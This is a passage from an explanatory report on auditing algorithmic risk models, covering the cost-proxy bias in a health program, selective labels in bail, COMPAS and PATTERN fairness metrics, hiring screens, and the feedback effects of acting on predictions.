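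Predicting chronic conditions instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients, from 14.1% to 26.7%. The rise was much smaller than in the swap, but a real model achieved it. The number of chronic conditions is also only a stand-in for need, since a patient with one advanced cancer may need more help than a patient with three mild conditions.

Doctors corrected very little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled in the program, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if patients had been picked at random from those with the same scores.

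The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The company repeated it on 3,695,943 patients across the country and confirmed the result, finding that at equal scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers then suggested a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Those figures come from a test on the company's data, so they don't show how many patients later got more care. The two sides also began an unpaid collaboration to build a better version of the model.

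Within days, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*, two New York State regulators wrote to the head of UnitedHealth Group on October 25, 2019. They called on the company to either show that the model, Impact Pro, was not discriminatory or stop using it.

An auditor who had only the scores and the costs would have cleared this model. The researchers found the problem because the hospital's records also contained diagnoses and laboratory results, which they could compare with the scores. An auditor who wants to test construct validity should therefore ask for outcomes that the developer did not use.

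### When a decision hides the outcome

Sometimes an earlier decision prevents anyone from seeing the outcome. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail. The court can see whether a defendant comes back and whether police arrest him again only if the judge releases him before trial.

An auditor can't leave detained people out of the test. Suppose judges usually detain young men charged with weapons offenses, but release the few who have a steady job and a parent in the courtroom. If the data don't record jobs or parents, the weapons charge will look harmless, because the only such men with known outcomes are the safest ones. A model trained on these data would give low scores to all young men with weapons charges, and those scores would look accurate in a test on released defendants.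 *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) makes the general point that such a model predicts whether a human's favorable prediction about a person will turn out to be right, rather than what that person will do.

Retraining can make things worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an extreme example in which a model accepts only people with a certain trait, and everyone it accepts has a good outcome. Retraining on these people pushes the weight on the trait to its maximum, because the data contain nobody without it.

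Outcomes are also recorded selectively outside the courts. Hospitals know the final diagnosis only for patients they tested, and *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) analyzes police data that show whether a person was carrying contraband only if officers searched that person. A summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes that decision-makers often care about what would have happened under a different decision, which no dataset records. Someone has to infer it from knowledge of the field, so a model can agree with the recorded labels and still be inaccurate.

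### Remedies and their assumptions

Auditors have several ways to deal with the missing outcomes. Suppose a court randomly assigns 100 defendants to each of two judges. The lenient judge releases 90, and police rearrest 18 of them before trial. The strict judge releases 60, and police rearrest 9 of them before trial.

**Comparing lenient and strict judges.** *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes a method called contraction, which earlier researchers had used on bail data. In the invented court, it would work like this:

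1. The auditor takes the 90 people whom the lenient judge released, because all their outcomes are known.
2. The model ranks them, and the auditor treats the 30 with the highest scores as detained. That leaves 60, as many as the strict judge released.
3. The auditor counts the arrests among these 60. If there were 6, the model did better than the strict judge, who had 9.

The comparison is fair only if both judges get similar defendants, which the lottery ensures apart from chance differences. It also assumes that judges affect arrests only by releasing or detaining people. If the lenient judge also orders people to report to an officer every week, the reporting might explain the lower number of arrests. And the result describes the lenient judge and the model together, because the judge had already detained 10 people whom the model might have released.

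The auditor can calculate the lowest and highest possible arrest rates if everyone were released, without guessing what detained people would have done. If the lenient judge had released all 100 defendants, there would have been at least 18 arrests, and at most 28 if all 10 detained people had also been arrested. For the strict judge, the range is 9 to 49. The lottery gave both judges the same kind of defendants, so the true rate has to be in both ranges, between 18% and 28%. With real data, the auditor would widen this range to allow for chance. The range narrows as the most lenient judge releases more people.

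Bounds need the same two assumptions, that cases are randomly assigned to judges and that a judge affects the outcome only through the release decision, but they don't require judges to agree about who is dangerous. Many studies that compare judges also assume monotonicity, which means that a lenient judge would release everyone whom a stricter judge releases. In *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments*, Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth (2025) note that statistical tests often reject this assumption, as does evidence from panels of judges ruling on the same cases. They prove that assuming monotonicity wouldn't narrow the bounds in the bail case, because people in jail cannot commit pretrial misconduct.

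Kolesár and colleagues applied their method to bail judges in New York City. The two assumptions were enough for a useful answer about releasing everyone. The bounds suggest that the people judges now detain would have higher rates of misconduct than those they release. But the same assumptions gave no information about the effect of a quota making the strictest 90% of judges release as many people as the most lenient 10%, because the stricter judges might choose to release exactly those people whom no judge releases now. To get an answer, the researchers also had to assume that judges in New York disagree no more often than data on panels of judges in São Paulo suggest.

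An auditor would calculate a separate range for each risk level. The range will usually be widest for high-risk defendants, because judges detain more of them.

If nearly every judge detains a certain kind of defendant, researchers can fill in the missing outcomes by assuming that these defendants would have been arrested if released. This assumes that judges are right when they agree. The method may be useful for training a model, but it is a poor basis for an audit, because a model that repeats the judges' shared mistakes would be scored as correct.

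**Following up random cases.** The most direct solution is to observe some of the missing outcomes. A hospital could test 200 patients, picked at random from 1,000 whom doctors had decided not to test. If 6 of them have the disease, the best estimate is that doctors missed 30 cases among the 1,000, though the true number could plausibly be from 14 to 64. The selection must be random, and the hospital must get a result for everyone selected. Quietly dropping patients whom doctors consider healthy would make the estimate unreliable. Where this method is possible, it gives the firmest evidence because it doesn't depend on comparing judges or doctors. A court would find it hard to justify releasing dangerous defendants at random, but it could justify it for defendants close to the threshold.

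Selective labels are much less of a problem for PATTERN than for a bail tool, because the revalidation follows people who have already left prison, whatever their score. The main doubt about PATTERN's target is whether an arrest is the right outcome to record.

### Can an audit decide what a model should predict?

There is a good argument that it can't:

1. An audit checks a model against stated criteria.
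2. A criterion for accuracy has to name an outcome, because a model can be accurate about costs and inaccurate about illness.
3. The right outcome depends on the purpose of the decision. A health program might aim to save money or to help the sickest patients.
4. Choosing a purpose is a value judgment, and no measurement of how well scores predict an outcome can make it.
5. An audit therefore can't decide which outcome a model ought to predict.

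The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), from Chicago Booth's Center for Applied AI, supports the fourth premise. It advises organizations to define the ideal target before they work with any data, because that target reflects their values. Ragnedda and Ruiu warn that an audit begun after an institution has chosen its goal may "certify an unequal policy with impressive technical documentation".

The argument is sound for the choice of purpose, but owners have usually stated a purpose already, and whether a recorded outcome serves it is largely a factual question. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, the health model's stated goal was to find patients with complex health needs. By that standard, the difference between 4.8 and 3.8 chronic conditions is evidence against the model, and an auditor can report it without taking a position on what health care is for. But the program was also meant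 to reduce costs, and no audit could determine how much illness to overlook for the sake of savings.

An auditor can still expose the choice by testing several outcomes. The table of three targets shows that switching from cost to chronic conditions would select many more Black patients, while the selected group's share of all costs would fall from 16.5% to 12.1%. A hospital that sees these figures has to defend its choice. Ragnedda and Ruiu would also require the auditor to identify who chose the objective, which alternatives they considered and why the stand-in represents the real goal. This takes little work and needs no outcome data. But an auditor can only test outcomes that someone has recorded, and the outcome that matters may not be among them.

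### Rearrest or reconviction for PATTERN

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) wants PATTERN to count only convictions for new crimes. In its submission in the National Institute of Justice's *Stakeholder Statements Submitted in Response to the Department of Justice’s Continued Review* (2022), the ACLU argues that arrests are a more reliable measure of what police do than of crime, and that a large percentage never lead to a conviction. It cites research that raises doubts even about arrests for violence. It also objects to counting returns to federal custody, because authorities watch people on supervised release closely and often send them back for breaking minor rules.

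According to the ACLU, the Justice Department gave two reasons in 2020 for keeping its definition of recidivism. It lacked data on convictions, and other federal agencies use a similar definition, which makes rates easier to compare. The second reason is weak, because the Bureau could publish arrest rates for comparison and still use convictions to decide who gets extra time credits. The ACLU also proposed leaving out returns to custody for technical violations and minor offenses. The department should already know why each person went back to prison, so an auditor with its records could test this change without waiting for conviction data.

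The Federal Bureau of Prisons' *FBOP Partners with UC Berkeley* (September 2023) announced a project with data science professors and students at the University of California, Berkeley, to look beyond rearrest in criminal history records. In August 2024, the National Institute of Justice wrote that using reconviction as the outcome might reduce some of the racial differences in PATTERN's predictions, but it could not say when the reconviction data would be ready. In January 2026, GAO reported that it was still too soon to tell whether researchers could collect and use the data.

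If the data arrive, an auditor could start by comparing the existing scores with convictions. A lower AUC for convictions would not show that arrests are the better target. Suppose that, at every score, 60% of the men with a new event on the general scale were convicted. The positive predictive value would fall from 68% to 41%, because fewer people would have the outcome. The AUC would fall from 0.775 to about 0.70, because the men who were arrested but not convicted would now count as successes despite their high scores. That is below the 0.714 that the National Institute of Justice calls "strong", even though the men's behavior would be the same.

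Auditors would learn more by checking whether the share of arrests that lead to conviction varies with the score, the type of offense or race. If it hardly varies, the two targets, arrest and conviction, will rank people in much the same way, and the dispute matters less than it seems. Large variation would mean that the choice of target affects who gets out of prison earlier.

Changing the target might not reduce the racial gap. On the general scale, Black people have fewer new events than white people with the same score. If their arrests also lead to conviction less often, testing the current scores against convictions would show a wider gap. Retraining the tool on convictions might narrow it by giving less weight to facts that predict arrests but not convictions.

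Convictions are a flawed measure of crime too. They depend on prosecutors, plea bargains and the quality of the defense lawyer. They take time, so a three-year follow-up would miss many convictions for arrests in the third year. Counting only convictions would also leave fewer events to analyze, making the results for the women's violent scale even less precise. The ACLU itself calls the switch to convictions a partial solution.

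Neither target includes crimes that police never solved. If two groups have different conviction rates, an auditor often cannot tell how much of the difference comes from behavior and how much from enforcement. The National Institute of Justice acknowledges this problem for group differences in its data generally. Confidential surveys asking former prisoners about their own offenses could provide a separate check, though some people would lie.

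## Whether the scores are equally valid for different groups

Even if everyone agreed that PATTERN should predict arrests, an auditor would still have to check the fourth claim behind the word "validated", that 37 points mean the same thing for a Black prisoner as for a white one. Auditors compare groups in several ways, and a model can pass one comparison and fail another:

- Calibration within groups: do people with the same score have the outcome equally often, whichever group they belong to?
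- Positive predictive value: is a higher-risk rating correct equally often in each group? If so, the model has "predictive parity".
- Error rates: do the groups have the same false positive rate, and the same false negative rate (the share of people with the outcome whom the model rated lower-risk)?
- Selection rates: does the model put the same share of each group above the threshold?

Selection rates are the easiest to check because auditors can calculate them without outcome data. For the same reason, they don't measure accuracy. If one group actually has the outcome more often, an accurate model will usually select more of its members.

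Scores can be calibrated for two groups without meeting predictive parity. Suppose every score is calibrated, but most of the people rated higher-risk in one group score just above the threshold, while most of those in the other score far above it. A higher-risk rating will then be correct less often in the first group.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, a commercial tool then sold by Northpointe, rates defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The newsroom ProPublica used a public records request to get the scores of everyone assessed there in 2013 and 2014.

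ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* used only pretrial assessments and matched them with court records by name and date of birth. When the reporters checked a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75% had errors. They then looked for new arrests within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. They counted a score of 5 or more, which COMPAS calls medium or high, as higher-risk.

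| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

*Calculated from the counts that ProPublica published.*

In *Machine Bias*, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) presented the error rates as evidence of racial bias. Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black people were almost twice as likely as white people to have been rated higher-risk. Among those who were arrested again, white people were far more likely to have been rated low-risk.

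Northpointe replied that ProPublica had chosen the wrong statistics. The company, later renamed Equivant, objects in its *Response to ProPublica* that these statistics don't take into account the different base rates of Black and white defendants. It preferred the last row of the table, where a higher-risk rating was correct about equally often for both groups. Flores and colleagues tested COMPAS for calibration and found that it passed.

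ProPublica and Northpointe used the same data, and some of ProPublica's own findings supported Northpointe. ProPublica found that COMPAS ranked people about equally well within each race. It also found that Black defendants reoffended somewhat more often than white defendants in every risk category, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the scores exaggerated Black defendants' risk.

The reporters had made one real mistake, separate from the one in dispute. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that an error in building the dataset had inflated the share of people with a new arrest from 36.2% to 45.1%. This hardly affected the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome. But it did affect the positive predictive value, Northpointe's favored measure. If the error rates stayed the same, correcting the data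 would lower that value from 61% to about 52% for all defendants together.

### Why both sets of figures could be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained the dispute with a short formula. Let *p* be the base rate, PPV the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates. For a group of *N* people:

1. The number who have the outcome is *pN*. The model correctly rates *pN* × (1 − FNR) of them as higher-risk.
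2. For every correct higher-risk rating there are (1 − PPV)/PPV incorrect ones. With a PPV of 60%, that is 40 incorrect ratings for every 60 correct ones.
3. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives.
4. The false positive rate is this number divided by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who don't have the outcome.

The *N* cancels, leaving:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, they can't have the same FPR. Here is an invented example with 1,200 people in each group:

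| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 40% |
| People with the outcome | 600 | 480 |
| Rated higher risk, with the outcome | 390 | 312 |
| Rated higher risk, without the outcome | 260 | 208 |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% |
| False negative rate | 35% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

Group A's false positive rate is higher because more of its members have the outcome. This leads to more correct high-risk ratings and also more incorrect ones. The false positive rate divides the incorrect ones by the number of people without the outcome, which is smaller in group A. Nobody treated the group more harshly in choosing the threshold or the weights.

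The owner could try to equalize the false positive rates by rating more of group B as higher-risk. But to reach 43% with a PPV of 60%, the model would have to miss only 2.5% of the people in group B who have the outcome, while still missing 35% in group A. The PPV, false positive rate and false negative rate can all be equal across the groups only if the base rates are equal or the model's higher-risk ratings are never wrong.

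In Broward County, the difference in base rates accounts for most of the gap in false positive rates. If we combine the white defendants' base rate with the Black defendants' PPV and FNR, the formula gives a false positive rate of 27%, much closer to the white defendants' actual 23% than to the Black defendants' 45%. Chouldechova also found a large imbalance when only scores of 8 or more counted as higher-risk, which is the threshold some critics thought ProPublica should have used.

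ProPublica also reported that, after controlling for age, sex, number of earlier crimes and later reoffending, Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score. Like error rates, this figure compares people with the same later outcome, so different base rates can affect it in a similar way, and it may not be separate evidence of bias.

None of this shows that COMPAS was fair. The base rates come from arrests, which are a flawed measure of crime. Even if arrests measured crime perfectly, 45% of the Black defendants who were not rearrested were still rated higher-risk. The formula explains why that figure is higher than the one for white defendants, but it doesn't justify detaining those Black defendants.

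An auditor can measure every quantity in the formula but can't determine which of them ought to be equal across groups. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Someone with the authority to make that choice should name the measure and the largest acceptable gap before the audit begins. Otherwise the model's owner and its critics can each publish the comparison that best supports their case.

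### PATTERN: the same score, different risks

Congress made part of the choice for PATTERN. The First Step Act requires a yearly comparison among "similarly classified prisoners", which is closer to Northpointe's approach than to ProPublica's. The Act also requires the department to reduce any "unwarranted" disparities as far as possible, but doesn't define "unwarranted" or set a limit.

The consultants test whether people with the same score have the same risk, using four logistic regressions for each scale. According to the National Institute of Justice's December 2021 report, they work like this:

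1. Predict recidivism from race and ethnicity alone. This measures the raw gap between groups.
2. Predict it from the PATTERN score alone, to confirm that the score works.
3. Use both together. If race still helps to predict recidivism among people with the same score, the score means different things for different groups. The report calls this "differential prediction".
4. Add an interaction between race and score, which tests whether the gap grows or shrinks as scores rise.

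Among men released in fiscal years 2014 and 2015, the odds of a new event on the general scale were 85% higher for Black men than for white men. Including the score in the regression removed almost all of this gap. The odds for Black men were then 2% lower, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The results for people released in fiscal year 2019 were worse. This table shows how much each group's chance of recidivism differed, on average, from that of white people with the same score:

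| | General, men | Violent, men | General, women | Violent, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −6.6 | +4.9 | −7.9 | +1.6 |
| Hispanic | −4.3 | +1.3 | −4.4 | +0.9* |
| Asian | −9.3 | −2.1* | −9.9* | −3.3* |
| Native American | +12.5 | +1.4* | +11.1 | +2.2* |

*Percentage points, from the National Institute of Justice's August 2024 report. An asterisk marks differences that are not statistically significant.*

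A minus sign means that PATTERN overpredicts the group's risk relative to white people, because its members have fewer new events than white people with the same score. A plus sign means that it underpredicts. One passage in the 2021 report mixes up the two.

The word "relative" matters because PATTERN gives points, not probabilities. The minus 6.6 could equally mean that the tool underpredicts white men's risk relative to Black men's. The regressions show that the same score stands for different risks in the two groups, but they don't show which group's scores are right.

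The gap is large enough to affect time credits. The odds of a new event were 29% lower for Black men than for white men with the same score. If each point raises the odds by about 6%, this difference equals about 6 points. A Black man with 43 points would then have roughly the same risk as a white man with 37, but the Black man would be rated medium risk and the white man low. The Black man would have to complete two qualifying courses to lower his score to 37.

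The gap for Black men on the general scale has also grown, from 0.5 points for those released in 2014 and 2015 to 2.1 in 2016, 3.0 in 2017 and 6.6 in 2019. The National Institute of Justice suggests that changes in arrest rates over time may have contributed. Those changes can't fully explain the gap for Black women, because the tool already overpredicted their risk in the data used to build it.

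An average over all scores can also understate the gap at a risk threshold, where it matters most. Among women released in 2014 and 2015, the general scale overpredicted risk by an average of about 6 percentage points for both Black and Hispanic women. At a score of 35, then the threshold for medium risk, it overpredicted by about 10 percentage points. White women with that score had a 54% chance of a new event, while Black and Hispanic women had a 44% chance.

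For Native Americans, the general scales instead underestimate risk. Of the Native American men rated minimum or low risk, 53% had a new event. One possible reason given in the 2021 report is that some prisoners' criminal histories look shorter than they are. Until recently, tribal reservations reportedly did not have to send arrest information to the national law enforcement network.

Chance is unlikely to explain all of these differences. The 2021 report tested four groups against white people on four scales in three sets of releases, for a total of 48 tests. If PATTERN predicted equally well for everyone, about 2 of them would have been significant at the usual 5% level, but the consultants found 28.

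### PATTERN's error rates and the attempts to fix them

The general scale for men also has a gap in error rates like the one in Broward County:

| Men, general scale | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian | Native American |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New event within three years | 43% | 50% | 42% | 28% | 72% |
| Rated medium or high risk | 38% | 59% | 39% | 26% | 65% |
| Positive predictive value | 72% | 66% | 66% | 67% | 83% |
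| False positive rate | 19% | 41% | 23% | 12% | 41% |
| False negative rate | 37% | 23% | 39% | 37% | 25% |

The National Institute of Justice correctly points out that no tool can equalize all these rates when base rates differ, but this is a weaker defense here than it was for COMPAS. The base rates for Black and white men are only 7 points apart, compared with 12 in Broward County, yet the gap in false positive rates is just as wide. If white men had the same 50% base rate as Black men and kept their PPV and FNR, their false positive rate would rise from 19% to only about 25%, well below the 41% for Black men.

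Part of the remaining gap comes from what PATTERN counts. Only 12% of the Black men were in the lowest band for criminal history, compared with 33% of the white men, and fewer of the Black men were over 50. As a result, more of the Black men score above the threshold. Some of their extra points reflect a higher risk of arrest, but the regressions suggest that others do not reflect any added risk.

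The Attorney General's new thresholds of April 2022 reduced the tool's racial impact, according to the department. They changed who gets a medium or high rating but could not affect how often people with a given score, such as 43 points, get arrested. They therefore could not remove differential prediction, where the same score corresponds to different arrest rates in different groups.

The consultants also tried to find the items that caused the most differential prediction and adjust their points. This helped with some comparisons, but with five groups, a change that corrects overprediction for one can worsen underprediction for another. The violent scale for men underpredicts for Black men, so taking points off every Black prisoner's score on both scales would make the violent scale less accurate.

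PATTERN already has separate scales for men and women, and a separate scale for each race would probably be more accurate. But two prisoners with identical records would then get different scores because of their race, which raises constitutional concerns about equal protection. The audit measured the problem, but choosing a remedy is a legal and political decision.

### How an average can hide a gap

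Suppose a company uses a separate model for each of ten jobs, and every job has 100 Black and 100 white applicants. For nine of the jobs, the model recommends 60 people from each group. For the tenth, it recommends 60 white applicants and 30 Black ones. Someone who combines the results for all ten jobs will find that the models recommended 60% of white applicants and 57% of Black applicants, and may miss the much larger gap in the tenth job.

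Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in real data in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. They studied 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, submitted between December 2018 and December 2022. All the employers used the same vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and planning ability. A model then decided whether to recommend each applicant, based on training data from at least 50 current employees who had played the games. On average, 42% of applications got no recommendation, which the researchers treat as a rejection because employers had too many applications to read them all.

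The researchers used the test for "adverse impact" from US employment guidelines. It has two parts:

- The impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, must be below 0.8. This is known as the four-fifths rule.
- The difference must be statistically significant.

Across all applications, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio was 0.90, so every group passed. Researchers from pymetrics had reached the same conclusion in an earlier study.

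The results were different when Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately:

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Same, without correcting for the number of tests | 17.6% | 8.5% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to such positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |

The correction is necessary because, among several hundred tests, some will look significant by chance. It keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%. Even with the correction, about a quarter of applications from Black applicants went to positions with adverse impact against them. If Black applicants for those positions had been recommended at the same rate as the group with the highest rate, 11,513 more of their applications would have advanced.

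Sorting the positions into broad occupations was not enough to reveal the problem. Almost every occupation had an impact ratio above 0.8 for every group. The exception was architecture and engineering, where the ratio was 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants. The researchers therefore recommend that auditors test each position separately. They note that the guidance for New York City's bias audit law appears to allow a vendor to pool data from many employers.

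The study measures selection rates and has no data on who would have done the job well, so it can't show whether the scores are less accurate for Black applicants. Adverse impact can justify an investigation but doesn't by itself make a model illegal. The study also has no data on whom the employers finally hired, and results may differ for other vendors, especially those that screen résumés.

Race was also missing for most applicants because many employers did not let pymetrics ask. The researchers had to leave out positions where fewer than 30 people had stated their race, so they expect that they undercounted the problem. This is plausible for the number of people affected, but the percentages are less certain because the applicants and employers with missing data may differ from the rest.

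### When a group is too small for a verdict

Testing smaller groups reveals gaps that an average hides, but it leaves less data for each test. Suppose a model recommends 24 of 40 white applicants and 4 of 10 Black applicants for a position. The impact ratio is 0.67, well below the four-fifths threshold, but a difference this large could easily be chance, so the model passes for that position. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, it would fail. A pass for a small group may therefore mean only that there was too little data to fail the model.

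PATTERN's 2019 data contain an extreme case. They include 96 Asian women, of whom one had a new arrest for violence within three years. The National Institute of Justice reports these results for them on the violent scale:

| Measure | Result | What it is based on |
|---|---|---|
| AUC at first assessment | 0.521 | One woman's rank among 96 |
| AUC at last assessment | 0.716 | The same woman's rank, later |
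| Positive predictive value | 0% | None of 5 higher-rated women had an arrest |
| Negative predictive value | 99% | 90 of 91 lower-rated women had no arrest |
| False negative rate | 100% | The one woman with an arrest had a lower rating |

Only one of the 96 Asian women was arrested, and without her arrest no AUC could have been calculated. Her score was higher than those of about 68 of the other 95, which gives an AUC of 0.716. That is just above 0.714, the institute's threshold for calling PATTERN a "strong" predictor for Asian women. Her score at her first assessment made the tool look little better than guessing.

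The report's 95% interval for the later AUC, 0.618 to 0.813, makes the estimate look more precise than it is, because only one Asian woman in the data was arrested for violence. Her score can't show how the scores of other such women would vary, and the interval doesn't allow for the possibility that the next one would have the lowest score in the group.

The false negative rate of 100% is no more informative, because it is based on one case and the true rate could plausibly be anything from about 3% to 100%. Even the share of Asian women with a violent arrest is uncertain. It was 1% in this group, but the true figure could be as high as 5.7%, so an auditor can't rule out that it equals the 4.4% for white women.

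The institute warns readers to be cautious about these figures, and marks error rates based on fewer than 30 people in any cell of the two-by-two table. Replacing the AUC with "too few events to assess" would be better, because a reader who sees 0.716 in a table with 119 other AUCs will probably take it as a reliable result. Auditors should set a minimum number of events before they see the data, not just a minimum number of people, because a group can be large enough to estimate a selection rate but have too few events to estimate an AUC. For example, 96 people would be enough to estimate a selection rate to within about 10 percentage points, however few events they had.

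An auditor could get more events by using a more common outcome. On the general scale, 16 of the 96 women had a new event and the AUC was 0.860, with an interval from 0.721 to 0.999. That is some evidence that the general scale ranks Asian women better than chance, but it can't replace evidence about violence.

The auditor could also combine several years. The published results for releases in fiscal years 2014 to 2017 and 2019 cover 618 Asian women. If 2% of them had a violent arrest, the auditor would still have only about 12 to study. Combining years assumes that the scores meant the same thing throughout, and the growing gap for Black men is a reason to doubt that.

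## Whether using the model improves decisions

The fifth of the six claims behind the word "validated" is that using the model improves decisions. Hospitals and prisons use risk models because they expect this improvement. Accurate scores don't guarantee it, since staff may ignore them or respond in a way that doesn't help. Acting on the scores also changes the outcomes that auditors use to measure accuracy.

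### How acting on a prediction changes its accuracy

Suppose a model flags hospital patients who will die without extra treatment, and it is right about all of them. If doctors treat and cure them all, none of the predicted deaths occurs and the model looks wrong. If the hospital instead decides that flagged patients are beyond help and denies them treatment, they all die and the model looks right.

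Imperfect models have the same problem. In a hypothetical example, a model estimates a 40% risk of death for 100 patients, whom it flags, and a 5% risk for another 900. These predictions are correct as long as everyone gets the usual care.

| Care for flagged patients | Deaths among the 100 flagged | Deaths among the 900 others | Positive predictive value | AUC | Observed-to-expected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
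| Usual care | 40 | 45 | 40% | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Early treatment that saves them all | 0 | 45 | 0% | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| No intensive care | 90 | 45 | 90% | 0.83 | 1.59 |

The model's AUC and positive predictive value are highest where the most patients die. The observed-to-expected ratio is a better warning sign because it moves away from 1 in both of the other cases. But a ratio of 0.53 could also mean that the model overestimated risk from the start, and auditors can't tell which explanation is right from records made after the model was introduced.

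A prediction is self-fulfilling if acting on it helps make it come true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example about radiotherapy for people with terminal cancer. A medical center wants to treat fewer of them because of the side effects, so it uses a model to pick those likely to live longest. The model favors patients with slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiation, so the patients who lose the treatment are the ones it would have helped. Without it they die sooner, as the model predicted, which raises the model's AUC.

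What a change in AUC means depends on how doctors treated patients before they had the model. Suppose they start giving a drug only to high-risk patients. If nobody got the drug before, a fall in AUC means that it is helping high-risk patients. If everybody got it before, a fall means that low-risk patients are doing worse without it. An auditor who knew only the AUCs from before and after the change might recommend withdrawing a model that saves lives.

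Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, its use has not changed the outcome it predicts. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. This is slightly overstated, since a model could spare patients a treatment that has side effects and does them no good. The proof is also limited to models with a single yes-or-no input. With more inputs, a new treatment policy could help some patients and harm others with the same score, and the model would still look calibrated.

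An auditor can avoid these distortions by measuring accuracy before anyone acts on the scores, as researchers at Mass General Brigham did when they hid the sepsis scores from doctors. PATTERN's August 2024 revalidation also avoided them, because the people in it had left prison before the Bureau started using the tool. Later revalidations won't have this advantage. The Bureau now gives lower-risk prisoners extra time credits, which can move them to a halfway house earlier. If the earlier move makes them less likely to be arrested again, PATTERN's AUC will rise even though its scores are no better.

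### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran the Dropout Early Warning System, which estimated each middle school student's chance of graduating from high school on time. It used more than 40 facts, including test scores, family income and race. Each year it labeled about 11% of students high risk and 6% moderate risk, and schools could look up the results on a website.

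*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compares predictions for about 215,000 eighth graders with whether they graduated on time. The predictions ranked students well, with an AUC of 0.80. Nearly 97% of students rated low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those rated moderate-risk and under 70% of those rated high-risk.

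The system's predictions were too pessimistic, especially for white students. Among students with an 80% chance of graduating, it predicted a chance of about 35% for white students and about 60% for non-white students. A school that started with the students given the lowest chance would have helped white students before non-white students who needed help just as much.

Perdomo and colleagues tested whether a high-risk label helped students by using a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above and just below a threshold. Most students got the label if their predicted chance of graduating was below about 75.5%. Students at 75% and 76% are very similar, but schools were supposed to attend to those at 75% first. If those students graduate more often than expected from the general trend in scores, the label probably caused the difference.

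Among 1,888 students close to the threshold, the label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2 to 11.6. Changing a label from low to moderate risk raised it by an estimated 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1. An effect of 4.8 points would be large, about the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But both intervals include zero, so the labels may have had no effect. If the estimate stayed at 4.8 points, ruling that out would take about twice as many students near the threshold.

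The comparison included only districts that logged on to the website at least once a year, so failure to look at the scores can't fully explain the result. The department advised schools to start with high-risk students but, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, gave them no prescriptive guidelines on how to act on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what the schools did. If the true effect was zero, an auditor could not tell whether schools did nothing extra for high-risk students or gave them help that didn't work.

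### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide whether a report of possible child neglect needs an investigation. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has shown them a score from 1 to 20 that estimates the chance a court will remove a child from the home within two years. For most families with a score of 18 or more, the software selects an investigation by default, and only a supervisor can overrule it. Investigators never see the score, so it can't directly influence their decision about removing a child.

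Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, studied 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019. For reports made between 2013 and the tool's introduction, they had the scores its current version would have given, so they could compare decisions about families with similar scores before and after screeners had the tool.

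Before the tool was introduced, screeners sent an investigator 10.9 percentage points more often when a report involved a Black child than when it involved only white children. The gap then shrank by an estimated 3.3 points. Among families with scores of 18 to 20, it shrank by 6.0 points, about 65% of the earlier gap in that group. The overall gap grew again in later years, but the improvement among high-scoring families lasted. This suggests that investigating high-scoring families by default had more effect than showing screeners the score.

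Screening decisions also seem to have become more accurate:

| Share of all neglect reports | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not investigated, but a child entered foster care within six months | 1.5% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| Investigated, but no allegation confirmed | 21.7% | 17.8% | 24.8% | 20.2% |

*From Rittenhouse and colleagues.*

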